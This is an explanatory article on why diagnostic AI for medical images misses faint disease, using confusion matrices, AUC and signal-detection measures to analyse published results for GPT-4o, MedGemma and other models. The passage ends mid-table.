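# When diagnostic AI defaults to "normal": faint disease, missed cases and the cost of errors in screening

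## What a diagnostic model outputs and what counts as a miss

Diagnostic AI for medical images analyses a chest X-ray, a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a photograph of the retina or a similar image, and returns a judgement about disease. It can wrongly report a disease that the patient does not have, or report "normal" for a patient who is ill. Some systems mostly make the second error, especially when the signs of disease are faint. To tell whether a system does this, one needs to know what it outputs and how that output becomes a yes or no.

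### Classifiers and vision-language models

An image classifier is a neural network trained on a large set of labelled images to give a new image a number for each disease it covers. The scale varies by product. ProFound AI, a commercial program for mammograms, scores each examination from 0 to 100. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran it on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme. The median score was 7 overall and 67 for cancers found at screening. MammoScreen, the software in *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening*, marks the position of each suspicious spot and scores it from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low suspicion and 7 to 10 means high. The classifier in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* gives a probability for each of five severity grades of diabetic retinopathy, which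 is damage to the retina from diabetes.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five such models 6,048 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Each question named one finding, and the model had to start with "Yes" or "No" and then explain its answer briefly. One X-ray showed a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a model with extra medical training, answered "No" and described well-expanded lungs with no air outside them, in wording that gave a reader no warning of the error.

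These models can also draft a whole report, which has no "Yes" or "No" to count. A person or a second program has to extract one from the text, and a disease that the draft omits normally counts as a "no". Even a short answer can contain two outputs that disagree. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three commercial models about medical images but gave them only a short description of the patient and no image. In some replies, the model wrote that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. An auditor reading the prose would record that the model had declined to answer, while a hospital database storing the field would record a diagnosis.

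### How a score becomes an answer

To turn a classifier's score into an answer, someone has to set a decision threshold, the lowest score that counts as diseased. Blum and colleagues chose 23 for ProFound AI, and the program flagged the 18.6% of mammography examinations that scored 23 or more. The rest counted as normal, whether they scored 2 or 22.

Some systems have a threshold that nobody chose. The retinal classifier's original rule was to report the most probable of five grades, with the two mildest counting as negative and the other three as positive. In an invented example, an image gets probabilities of 0.40 and 0.05 for the negative grades and 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 for the positive ones. The positive grades add up to 0.55, so a positive grade is more likely than not, but the patient gets a negative result because the single most probable grade, at 0.40, is negative.

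Vision-language models have a similar hidden score. Before such a model writes its first word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write, and Kale and Bajwa read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". With random sampling switched off, the model writes the more likely of the two, which amounts to a threshold of one half. In Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, "Yes" got on average 2.6% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" on the 432 X-rays that showed a pneumothorax, and the model answered "No" to all of them.

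### One thousand people in four cells

A confusion matrix is a table that counts cases by their true class (rows) and the class the model assigned them (columns). In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease.

| | Model answers "diseased" | Model answers "normal" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 8 true positives | 2 false negatives | 10 |
| Healthy | 99 false positives | 891 true negatives | 990 |
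| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The two false negatives are the misses, and the 99 false positives are the false alarms. Prevalence is the share of examined people who have the disease, here 1%. Sensitivity, called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of ill people whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it calls normal. At the time of the examination, a doctor doesn't know whether the patient is ill and needs to know how likely the model's result is to be correct. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill, and negative predictive value is the share of people with a "normal" result who are healthy.

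Accuracy is simply the share of all answers that are right, and with a rare disease it misleads badly. Compare the model above with a useless one that answers "normal" to everybody:

| Measure | Calculation for the model | The model | Always "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | 891 of 990 | 90% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 8 of 107 | 7.5% | undefined, as it flags nobody |
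| Negative predictive value | 891 of 893 | 99.8% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 899 of 1,000 | 89.9% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of 80% and 90% | 85% | 50% |

The useless model is nine points more accurate. The same thing happens with real patients. Blum and colleagues counted 130 cancers in their 22,673 examinations, or about 6 per 1,000, so a program that called every mammogram normal would have been 99.4% accurate. At a threshold of 23, ProFound AI had a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 81.8%, so its accuracy was about 82%.

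Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, removes this illusion because a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 at any prevalence. But it weights sensitivity and specificity equally, and in medicine the two almost never matter equally, because a missed disease and a false alarm have different consequences. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object for this reason to choosing a threshold with the closely related Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Blum and colleagues used that index to choose their threshold of 23.

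### ROC curve and AUC

Each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity values, called its operating point. In the invented group, a lower threshold might catch 9 of the 10 ill people and raise 297 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. A higher threshold might catch only 5 and raise 10 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all these points, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis.

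The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve as the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The invented group contains 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. The three operating points above are consistent with an AUC of about 0.9, which means the ill person scores higher in roughly 8,900 of those pairs. A model that cannot separate the two groups has an AUC of 0.5.

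AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures discrimination and is unaffected by the choice of threshold. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would put even women at extreme risk below any sensible threshold, but the AUC would stay at 0.91. Kale and Bajwa found a milder version of this problem in practice. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google, had an AUC of 0.795 for pneumothorax when they ranked the X-rays by its hidden score, but its written answers caught only 38% of the cases. A respectable AUC is therefore no evidence that a model catches disease in actual use. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, makes the same distinction, using d-prime for how well the model separates the groups and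 a criterion for its bias toward one answer.

### Where the true answer comes from

Counting a model's misses requires another source to establish who was really ill. That source was usually called the "gold standard". *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* uses "reference standard" instead, because supposed gold standards have often turned out to be doubtful. Kale and Bajwa faced this problem because the labels in their main collection of X-rays came from software that had read the radiologists' reports. They therefore repeated the pneumothorax test on a collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax on the image. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision again found none of the 432 cases, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the misses.

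Misses are harder to count in screening because women whose mammograms look normal don't get biopsies, so any cancer they have is found later. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due, and the number of misses depends heavily on whether evaluators include these cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports both counts. When the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores were treated as normal, the system missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers found by screening (1.8%) and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%), or 9.4% of all the cancers together. The 1.8% figure understates the system's misses because it covers only cancers that radiologists had already found. The 34.5% figure probably overstates them, since some interval cancers may have been invisible or absent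 at the time of screening.

### Screening and diagnosis

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms. WHO Regional Office for Europe's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) contrasts it with early diagnosis, which starts with people who have symptoms and requires examining far fewer people. *NHS screening explained*, a British government guide, compares the screening test to a sieve that most people pass through. Those who remain are offered further investigation. A positive screen is therefore a reason for more tests and not yet a diagnosis.

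The first difference between the two settings is prevalence. Suppose the invented model, with the same sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, moves to a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. It now flags 160 ill people and 80 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value rises from 7.5% to 67%. A "normal" result becomes less reliable. In the clinic, 40 of the 760 patients who receive one are ill, or 1 in 19, compared with 2 of 893, or about 1 in 450, in the screened group. The low rate of missed disease among "normal" results in screening has little to do with the model, since the useless model's "normal" results were also right 99% of the time.

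Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on 894 women with an ovarian tumour, which was malignant in 434 of them. At a threshold of 10%, its confusion matrix contained 414 true positives, 20 false negatives, 164 false positives and 296 true negatives. The model was right for 79% of the women, while calling every tumour benign would have been right for 51%, so accuracy alone would have been enough here to identify a model that always answered "benign".

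The invented example assumed that sensitivity stays the same when the model moves to a new setting. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* allows that assumption only where the settings and the study populations are similar, which is often not true of a screening programme and a clinic. People with symptoms tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see on an image, so a sensitivity measured in hospital patients probably overstates how well the same model would detect the faint early signs that screening exists to find. After a false "normal", a patient with a cough or a lump still has the symptom and may well come back, but someone without symptoms has no such prompt, and the programme may not call them again for two years. The WHO Regional Office for Europe adds that a false negative can lead people and their doctors to ignore important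 symptoms that appear in the meantime.

### What "default to normal" means

A model defaults to normal when it tends to output "no disease" for images that give little evidence either way. In the extreme case, it labels every patient normal. A milder version detects obvious tumours but misses faint ones, and raises few false alarms.

This tendency depends on the model and the question, and the opposite tendency also occurs. On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Kale and Bajwa found that MedGemma caught 95% of cases but also flagged 68% of the X-rays without it. On pneumothorax, the same model missed 62% of cases and flagged only about 5% of the X-rays without one. Results also varied when models had no medical image to assess. Kale and Bajwa's five models all answered "no" when shown a plain grey square and asked about a finding, while Vohra's models often named a disease when given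 no image. The two studies used different models and asked different questions, so it is hard to say which explains the difference in results.

People often call a model that leans toward normal "conservative", but the word is ambiguous. An engineer may use it for a model that reports disease only when the evidence is strong, while a doctor who runs a screening programme may use it for one that avoids missing disease by flagging anyone doubtful for another test. The first model has a high threshold and the second a low one, so they make opposite errors. A hospital that asks a vendor for a "conservative" setting could get either, so it would do better to specify the sensitivity and specificity it wants.

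## Reading the confusion matrix for a lean toward normal

When a model defaults to normal, many ill people appear in the "normal" column of its confusion matrix, and the model misses early disease more often than advanced disease. The figures in *Assessing the Diagnostic Capabilities of ChatGPT-4 Omni in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Fundoscopy* (Chetla, Samayamanthula and colleagues, 2025) show this clearly. The team asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to grade diabetic retinopathy in 2,500 photographs of the retina, with 500 for each of five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The photographs came from a public competition dataset in which a single specialist had graded each one. Mild disease is often no more than a few microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels. In proliferative disease, the most advanced grade, abnormal new vessels grow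 and can bleed.

The GPT-4o tests ran from July to October 2024. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and newer models can behave quite differently on retinal photographs.

Chetla and colleagues tried eight prompts. Three listed all five grades as possible answers. Prompt 1 presented the photograph as a medical exam question, prompt 2 presented it as a finding from a clinical examination, and prompt 3 included an instruction to act as an ophthalmologist. Four more allowed only two answers, "no retinopathy" or one named grade. The last allowed three grades of disease but not "normal".

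### Down the column, then across the rows

A lean toward normal shows in the total of the "normal" column. Under prompt 3, GPT-4o called 1,604 photographs normal, although only 500 were. Of the 1,604, about 446 showed healthy eyes, 457 showed mild retinopathy and some 700 showed moderate disease or worse. A photograph called normal was therefore slightly more likely to show mild disease than a healthy eye.

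These totals depend on prevalence, and four in five of the photographs showed disease, far more than any screening programme would see. To remove this effect, divide each cell by the total of its row. Under prompt 3, GPT-4o called 90% of the healthy eyes normal and 91% of the eyes with mild disease. The published counts for prompt 2 allow a fuller comparison:

| True grade | Called normal | Share of the row |
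|---|---|---|
| None | 441 | 89% |
| Mild | 451 | 90% |
| Moderate | 376 | 75% |
| Severe and proliferative together | about 296 | about 30% |

The share of "normal" answers falls as the disease becomes more visible, whereas a model answering "normal" at random would have the same share in every row. The model therefore does respond to what is in the photograph, but mild disease apparently had no effect on its answers.

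Some row totals are slightly below 500 because Chetla and colleagues excluded replies in which the model refused, could not decide or left the answer blank. The published rates imply that this removed about 13 photographs under prompt 3, too few to change the overall result. The exclusion would matter much more for a model that refuses often, because a patient who gets no answer has not been flagged either.

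In the published tables, each grade is treated in turn as the condition to detect, including "no retinopathy". For that grade, a "false positive" is a diseased eye that the model called normal, which in screening is a miss. Sensitivity and specificity are also swapped. Under prompt 3, "no retinopathy" has a listed sensitivity of 90.3% and specificity of 41.9%. In the usual medical sense, GPT-4o had a *specificity* of 90.3% and a sensitivity of 41.9%, meaning that it flagged 41.9% of the diseased eyes. A hurried reader who sees low specificity and many false positives could conclude that the model raises too many alarms, when it actually misses too many diseased eyes.

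The two-answer prompts give the simplest view of sensitivity by severity. The counts show that Chetla and colleagues used about 250 photographs per group. GPT-4o flagged 12.9% of the eyes with mild disease, 39.2% with moderate, 58.0% with severe and 56.4% with proliferative disease. The drop between the last two groups amounts to four photographs and is probably chance. It is more worrying that sensitivity levels off below 60%. Given a choice between "no retinopathy" and "proliferative retinopathy", the model classified 109 of 250 eyes with proliferative disease as normal. Faint signs explain the misses in mild disease but hardly explain those in proliferative disease.

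### How accuracy can hide the misses

GPT-4o was not better at recognizing disease than at recognizing healthy eyes, even though Chetla and colleagues report that accuracy under the five-answer prompts averaged 51% for "no retinopathy" and around 70–80% for the other grades. These figures are one-against-the-rest accuracies. For mild disease, an answer counts as correct if it is "mild" for a mild eye or anything other than "mild" for any other eye. Calling a proliferative eye normal therefore counts as correct in the figure for mild disease.

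Under prompt 3, GPT-4o answered "mild" about 206 times and was right about 14 times. Picking 206 photographs at random would have found about 41 mild ones. The model also avoided the label "mild" for about 1,808 of the 2,000 photographs that were not mild. Its accuracy for the mild grade was therefore (14 + 1,808) / 2,500, or 73%, with a sensitivity of 2.8%. Prompts 1 and 2 gave accuracies of 75% and 73% with sensitivities of 3% and 4%. A model that never answered "mild" would have scored 80% accuracy. The contrast is even clearer for severe disease, where GPT-4o recognized about 11 of 500 severe eyes under prompt 3 but had an accuracy of 79.5%.

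Averaging the one-against-the-rest accuracies inflates the score because each wrong answer counts as an error in only two of the five tallies, the one for the true grade and the one for the grade the model chose. It counts as correct in the other three. If *e* is the share of wrong answers and *K* the number of grades, the average is 1 − 2*e*/*K*. Under prompt 3, GPT-4o graded about 26% of the photographs correctly, where blind guessing would give 20%. So *e* is about 0.74 and the average is 1 − 2 × 0.74 / 5, or about 70%. With more grades, the same share of correct answers would give a higher average.

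The paper's headline comparison has another flaw. It compares GPT-4o's sensitivity of 47.7% and specificity of 73.8% with the 87.2% and 90.7% of IDx-DR, a trained system that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018 for detecting more than mild retinopathy. But GPT-4o's figures are averages over three grades, taken from the prompt that offered only moderate, severe and proliferative disease. They measure how well the model told those grades apart. The model could not miss a patient's disease by calling the eye normal, because the prompt did not offer "normal" as an answer.

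Prompt 2 gives a fairer figure. With it, the model classified as normal about 672 of the 1,500 eyes with more than mild disease, so its sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was at most 55%, and lower if it also called some of these eyes mild. The comparison with IDx-DR is still rough because the IDx-DR figure is based on different photographs.

### Weak discrimination or a high bar

A sensitivity of 13% can come from poor discrimination or from too high a threshold for answering "diseased". Lowering the threshold corrects the second problem, but no threshold helps a model that cannot separate diseased from normal cases.

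Radiologists faced this problem long before AI. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) cites a 1949 address to the Radiological Society of North America about radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement seemed mysterious until it emerged that some of them required more evidence than others before reporting disease.

Signal-detection theory assumes that every image produces some amount of evidence for disease. Healthy images produce a bell curve of values and diseased images produce another bell curve, usually centred higher. The reader, human or machine, answers "diseased" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and c is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between them. Both follow from two numbers in the confusion matrix:

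d-prime = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. In Excel it is NORMSINV. For proliferative disease, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.564 and a false-alarm rate of 0.048. The z values are 0.161 and −1.665, which gives a d-prime of 1.83 and a c of 0.75. The same calculation for all four two-answer prompts gives:

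| Disease offered as an answer | Sensitivity | Specificity | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 12.9% | 87.1% | 0.00 | 1.13 |
| Moderate | 39.2% | 86.3% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Severe | 58.0% | 92.0% | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Proliferative | 56.4% | 95.2% | 1.83 | 0.75 |

A positive c means a lean toward "normal" and a negative one a lean toward "diseased". Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, so it is worth checking the sign before comparing papers. Psychologists also often call d-prime "sensitivity", which has another meaning in medicine. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to language models that must decide when to act, and calls a positive c "conservative", an ambiguous word.

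GPT-4o flagged 32 of about 250 eyes with mild disease and 32 of about 250 healthy eyes, so it showed no ability to tell the two groups apart. Lowering the threshold would have flagged more eyes with mild disease and just as many more healthy ones. The c of 1.13 therefore measures only how seldom the model answered "mild". With groups this small, chance could move d-prime by about 0.3 in either direction, so the model may still have a weak ability to detect mild disease. Some of the specialist's "mild" labels may also have been wrong, which would make any model look worse at this grade.

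For proliferative disease, by contrast, d-prime was a respectable 1.83, and the model missed 44% of the cases largely because its threshold for calling an eye diseased was high. If d-prime stayed the same and c were zero, sensitivity and specificity would both be about 82%. In a group of 250 diseased and 250 healthy eyes, GPT-4o would then catch 205 cases instead of the 141 it caught, and raise about 45 false alarms instead of the 12 it raised. Like balanced accuracy, a c of zero weights missed cases and false alarms equally, so it is not necessarily the right target.

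*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses d-prime and c to test whether models can recognize an individual animal in two photographs, converts d-prime to balanced accuracy for a model with no lean. A d-prime of 0 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 50%, 0.5 to 60%, 1 to 69%, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy for proliferative disease was 76%, whereas a model with the same d-prime and no lean would reach 82%. GPT-4o's lean therefore lowered its accuracy by 6 percentage points, at least when both kinds of error have equal weight.

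If all four disease grades count as "diseased", d-prime was about 1.1 under each of the three five-answer prompts, while c was 0.85 for the exam question, 0.70 for the clinical finding and 0.75 for the ophthalmologist role. Changing the scenario shifted GPT-4o's threshold for reporting disease at most slightly, and its discrimination stayed about the same even when the prompt told it that it was a specialist.

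### What the two formulas assume

The formulas assume that the bell curves for healthy and diseased images are equally wide. That is doubtful here, because disease ranges from a few dots to widespread bleeding, while healthy eyes probably look more alike. When the widths differ, d-prime changes with the criterion and no longer measures discrimination alone. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the assumption cannot be tested with yes/no answers. The test requires graded answers, such as a classifier's scores or the probability a language model assigns to "Yes".

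*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the equal-width assumption on three small language models that answered trivia questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. For the two models trained to follow instructions, the narrower curve was often only about 0.6 times as wide as the other, judging by the slope of the transformed ROC curve. The exact ratio may not carry over to retinal photographs, which are very different from trivia questions. But if evidence from healthy eyes had 0.6 times the spread of evidence from diseased ones, GPT-4o's separation for proliferative disease would be about 1.4 when measured against the average spread of the two groups, instead of 1.8. Its separation for mild disease would fall below zero. The ranking of the grades would stay the same, but the separation values should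 not be treated as precise to two decimal places.

D-prime also can't be calculated directly when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This happens with Qwen2.5-VL, which caught none of 432 pneumothoraces in Kale and Bajwa's test. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flagged cases and 1 to the total number of cases, separately for the diseased and healthy groups. Qwen2.5-VL's sensitivity then becomes 0.5/433, with a z of about −3. But this result partly reflects the number of images in the test. With ten times as many pneumothoraces and still no hits, z would be lower even though the model had behaved the same way. For a model this extreme, the raw counts are more informative than d-prime.

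### Trained classifiers that lean the other way

As far as Chetla and colleagues know, GPT-4o had no training on labelled retinal photographs. Classifiers built for retinopathy can do far better on advanced disease. The one in *Dual-SwinOrd* recognized 171 of 172 healthy eyes in one collection and classified no proliferative case as normal, though in a harder collection it confused some mild disease with healthy eyes. *Transfer Learning and Optimized Machine Learning Techniques for Multiclass Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* reports extremely low sensitivity for mild disease in another trained classifier, which used low-resolution images that may have lost the smallest lesions. Mild retinopathy is evidently hard for specialized systems too, so GPT-4o's failure on proliferative disease is more unusual than its failure on mild disease.

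Two published matrices for other kinds of image show a lean toward disease. One is from *Enhanced Chest Disease Classification Using an Improved CheXNet Framework with EfficientNetV2-M* (Bahram, Omer and colleagues, 2025), whose classifier sorts chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), COVID-19 and tuberculosis. The other is from *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili, 2026), which uses optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, cross-sections of the retina made with light. Its classifier sorts them into normal, macular oedema (fluid in the central retina), drusen (small deposits that can precede more serious disease) and abnormal vessel growth beneath the retina.

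With all diseases pooled, the two classifiers compare with GPT-4o as follows:

| | GPT-4o, prompt 3 | Chest X-ray classifier | Retinal OCT classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased images called normal | 58% | 83 of 2,892 (2.9%) | 49 of 5,794 (0.8%) |
| Healthy images flagged | 10% | 87 of 723 (12.0%) | 180 of 5,139 (3.5%) |
| d-prime | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| c | 0.75 | −0.36 | −0.29 |

Both classifiers have a negative c, so more of their errors fall on healthy people. Yet both still call some subtle disease normal. The chest X-ray classifier called 5.3% of pneumonia cases and 4.8% of cardiomegaly cases normal, compared with 1.4% of tuberculosis cases and no COVID-19 cases. "Normal" accounted for 38 of its 65 errors on pneumonia cases. Bahram and colleagues suggest that early pneumonia and borderline heart enlargement can look much like a healthy chest.

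In the OCT matrix, the classifier's errors on macular oedema and drusen lean in opposite directions. It called 33 scans with macular oedema normal, more than half of its 60 errors on that disease. It called only 13 scans with drusen normal, but reported drusen in 96 healthy scans. Drusen are small, so faint signs do not always push a classifier toward "normal". A single c for the whole matrix would hide this difference, as would the overall accuracy of 95%, so a reader interested in a particular disease needs to check that disease's row.

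The chest X-ray paper's headline accuracy is also misleading. It is 96.45%, averaged over nine training runs, but the published matrix has 3,360 correct answers out of 3,615, or 92.9%. Average sensitivity across the five classes is 91.34%, and with classes of equal size this should equal plain accuracy. An error rate of 8.66% gives a one-against-the-rest accuracy of 96.5%, so the headline figure is probably an average of one-against-the-rest accuracies.

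Both papers may overstate how well their classifiers would do on new patients. Sherifi and colleagues split their data by image rather than by patient, so scans from one person could appear in both the training and test sets. Bahram and colleagues enlarged three of their disease classes with altered copies of existing X-rays (flipped or rotated, for example) before splitting the data. More than 60% of the pneumonia images were such copies, so the classifier may have trained on near-duplicates of its test cases. Because the normal class contained no copies, this overlap would have raised sensitivity more than specificity, and some of the classifier's apparent lean toward disease may come from how the test set was built.

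## Testing which way a model errs when signs of disease are faint

GPT-4o leaned toward "normal" on retinal photographs, but on X-rays of children's wrists it leaned the other way. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* gives its results for 500 children with a fracture and 500 without. GPT-4o flagged 427 of the broken wrists and 428 of the unbroken ones, which works out at a d-prime of about zero and a c of −1.06. The fractures were not invisible, because an ordinary image classifier caught 75% of them with a specificity of 89%. So a hospital cannot assume that a model will err in the same direction on a new kind of image, and has to test it on the question it wants answered. A thorough test has six steps:

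1. Grade the diseased cases by severity and calculate sensitivity for each grade.
2. Include enough healthy cases, from the same kind of patient.
3. Repeat the test on a second dataset.
4. Erase the lesion from some images and ask again.
5. Check whether the wording of the question pushes the model toward one answer.
6. Compare the model with a baseline that reports "normal" for everybody.

### Grade the diseased cases by severity

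A model's overall sensitivity depends on the proportion of faint cases in the test set. With the two-answer prompts, GPT-4o detected 13% of mild retinopathy cases and 58% of severe ones, so a tester could get almost any figure in between by changing the mix of mild and severe cases.

If a dataset has no severity grades, lesion size can stand in for them. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight freely downloadable models single slices from brain MRI scans and asked whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality. The patients had been treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. Specialists had outlined abnormalities on 840 of the slices and none on another 366.

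The models also had to state their confidence, but it was a poor warning of a miss. Average confidence hardly changed as lesion size increased, even where sensitivity nearly doubled. MedGemma-4B averaged 95% confidence while missing 58% of the abnormal slices. Gemma-4-12B's "no" answers averaged 90.5% confidence whether they were right or wrong. A user who checks only the low-confidence answers will therefore overlook many of the misses.

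Test sets often exclude the faintest cases. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues left out 70 slices on which the outlined area was smaller than 25 square millimetres, because they considered that too small to classify either way. This is reasonable for scoring yes/no answers, but a model that defaults to normal would probably do worst on such slices, so it is better to keep them as a separate group.

Each severity group also has to be large enough to measure the model's detection rate precisely. If a model catches half of 50 mild cases, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 if it catches half of 200.

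### Include enough healthy cases

Testing a model only on healthy cases can make a bad model look safe. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also tested their models on 2,682 slices from healthy volunteers. The two models with the highest specificity on those slices, InternVL2.5-8B (95.7%) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (83.7%), detected only 42% and 4% of the abnormal slices in the glioma patients.

The healthy cases should also resemble the diseased ones in every other respect. InternVL2.5-8B's specificity fell from 95.7% on the volunteers to 61.5% on the patients' slices without an outlined abnormality. The skull had been digitally removed from the patients' images but not from the volunteers', so differences in preparation may explain part of the drop.

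In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three findings: an enlarged heart, pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). For each finding, they gave all three models the same prompt and the same 1,500 chest X-rays, half with the finding and half without.

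GPT-5.4 caught 4.3% of the oedema cases, 29.3% of the enlarged hearts and 42.4% of the effusions, and its specificity was never below 97.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 97.3% of the oedema cases but also flagged 76% of the X-rays without oedema. Claude Opus 4.5 leaned towards reporting oedema, with a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 46.1% (c = −0.63), but towards reporting no effusion, with a sensitivity of 39.6% and a specificity of 86.3% (c = 0.68). A test on oedema alone would not have shown its tendency to miss effusions.

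GPT-5.4 missed the most disease of the three models, but it was also the best at ranking the X-rays by how likely they were to show each finding. It had the highest AUC on every finding, between 0.84 and 0.88. Haupt and colleagues calculated the AUC from each model's stated confidence, counting an "absent" with 60% confidence as a 40% probability of disease.

Comparing models by accuracy can mislead too. In *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues (2026) tested several models on IDRiD, an Indian collection of 516 retinal photographs, 348 showing retinopathy and 168 showing healthy eyes. MedGemma-1.5 had an accuracy of 88.2%, and GPT-5.2 had 77.9%. MedGemma-1.5 caught 92.6% of the diseased eyes and correctly identified 79.2% of the healthy ones, while GPT-5.2 caught 67.4% of the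 diseased eyes and correctly identified 99.6% of the healthy ones. If only one person in ten had retinopathy and these rates stayed the same, GPT-5.2 would be more accurate, at 96% against 81%.

IDRiD grades each eye from 0 to 4, but Nouyed and colleagues combined grades 1 to 4 into one diseased group. Their figures therefore cannot show whether the cases GPT-5.2 missed were mainly mild.

### Repeat the test on a second dataset

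Nouyed and colleagues repeated their test on 516 photographs from another collection, DeepDRiD, with the same numbers of healthy and diseased eyes. In the table, d-prime and c follow from the published rates by the formulas in the previous section:

| Model | Dataset | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | IDRiD | 67.4% | 99.6% | 77.9% | 3.1 | 1.10 |
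| Gemini 3 Flash | IDRiD | 84.8% | 96.4% | 88.5% | 2.8 | 0.39 |
| MedGemma-1.5 | IDRiD | 92.6% | 79.2% | 88.2% | 2.3 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | DeepDRiD | 45.6% | 93.1% | 61.0% | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | DeepDRiD | 73.2% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| MedGemma-1.5 | DeepDRiD | 80.5% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 1.8 | 0.04 |

On IDRiD, GPT-5.2 was the least accurate of the three models but had the highest d-prime. It may have separated healthy from diseased eyes better than MedGemma-1.5 and been less accurate only because its threshold for reporting disease was so high. If each model kept its own d-prime but had a c of zero, GPT-5.2 would classify about 94% of both healthy and diseased eyes correctly, and MedGemma-1.5 about 87%.

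That conclusion rests on very few false alarms. A specificity of 99.6% on 168 healthy eyes means that GPT-5.2 flagged, on average, less than one healthy eye per run. The paper's 95% interval of 99.0% to 100% covers only the variation between three runs on the same photographs, not the variation from sampling different healthy eyes. One false alarm in 168 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.3%, and at that rate GPT-5.2's d-prime would be 2.3, the same as MedGemma-1.5's. The assumption of equally wide bell curves is also least reliable at such extreme rates.

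The order reversed in the second dataset, where GPT-5.2's d-prime fell to 1.4, below MedGemma-1.5's 1.8. With only 168 healthy eyes, though, this difference is only just larger than chance would easily produce. GPT-5.2's lean toward normal was the more stable result. It missed a third of the diseased eyes in the first dataset and more than half in the second, and its c was high in both. Gemini 3 Flash's lean toward normal almost disappeared in the second dataset.

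The prompt has to stay the same across datasets, because even a few examples can change which way a model leans. When Nouyed and colleagues added five labelled photographs to the prompt on DeepDRiD, MedGemma-1.5's sensitivity fell from 80.5% to 66.7% and its specificity rose from 82.7% to 91.7%. Its d-prime stayed at 1.8 while c rose from 0.04 to 0.48, so the examples made it lean toward normal without making it better at telling diseased eyes from normal ones. With GPT-5.2, five examples instead raised sensitivity by 6 to 10 percentage points.

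Trained classifiers can swing much further. Nouyed and colleagues adapted RETFound and EyeCLIP, two networks that had already learned from large numbers of eye images, to the IDRiD photographs. They either retrained the last layers of the network (fine-tuning) or left the network alone and fitted a simple classifier to its output (a linear probe). They then tested the results on 1,600 DeepDRiD photographs:

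| Classifier | Sensitivity and specificity on IDRiD | On DeepDRiD |
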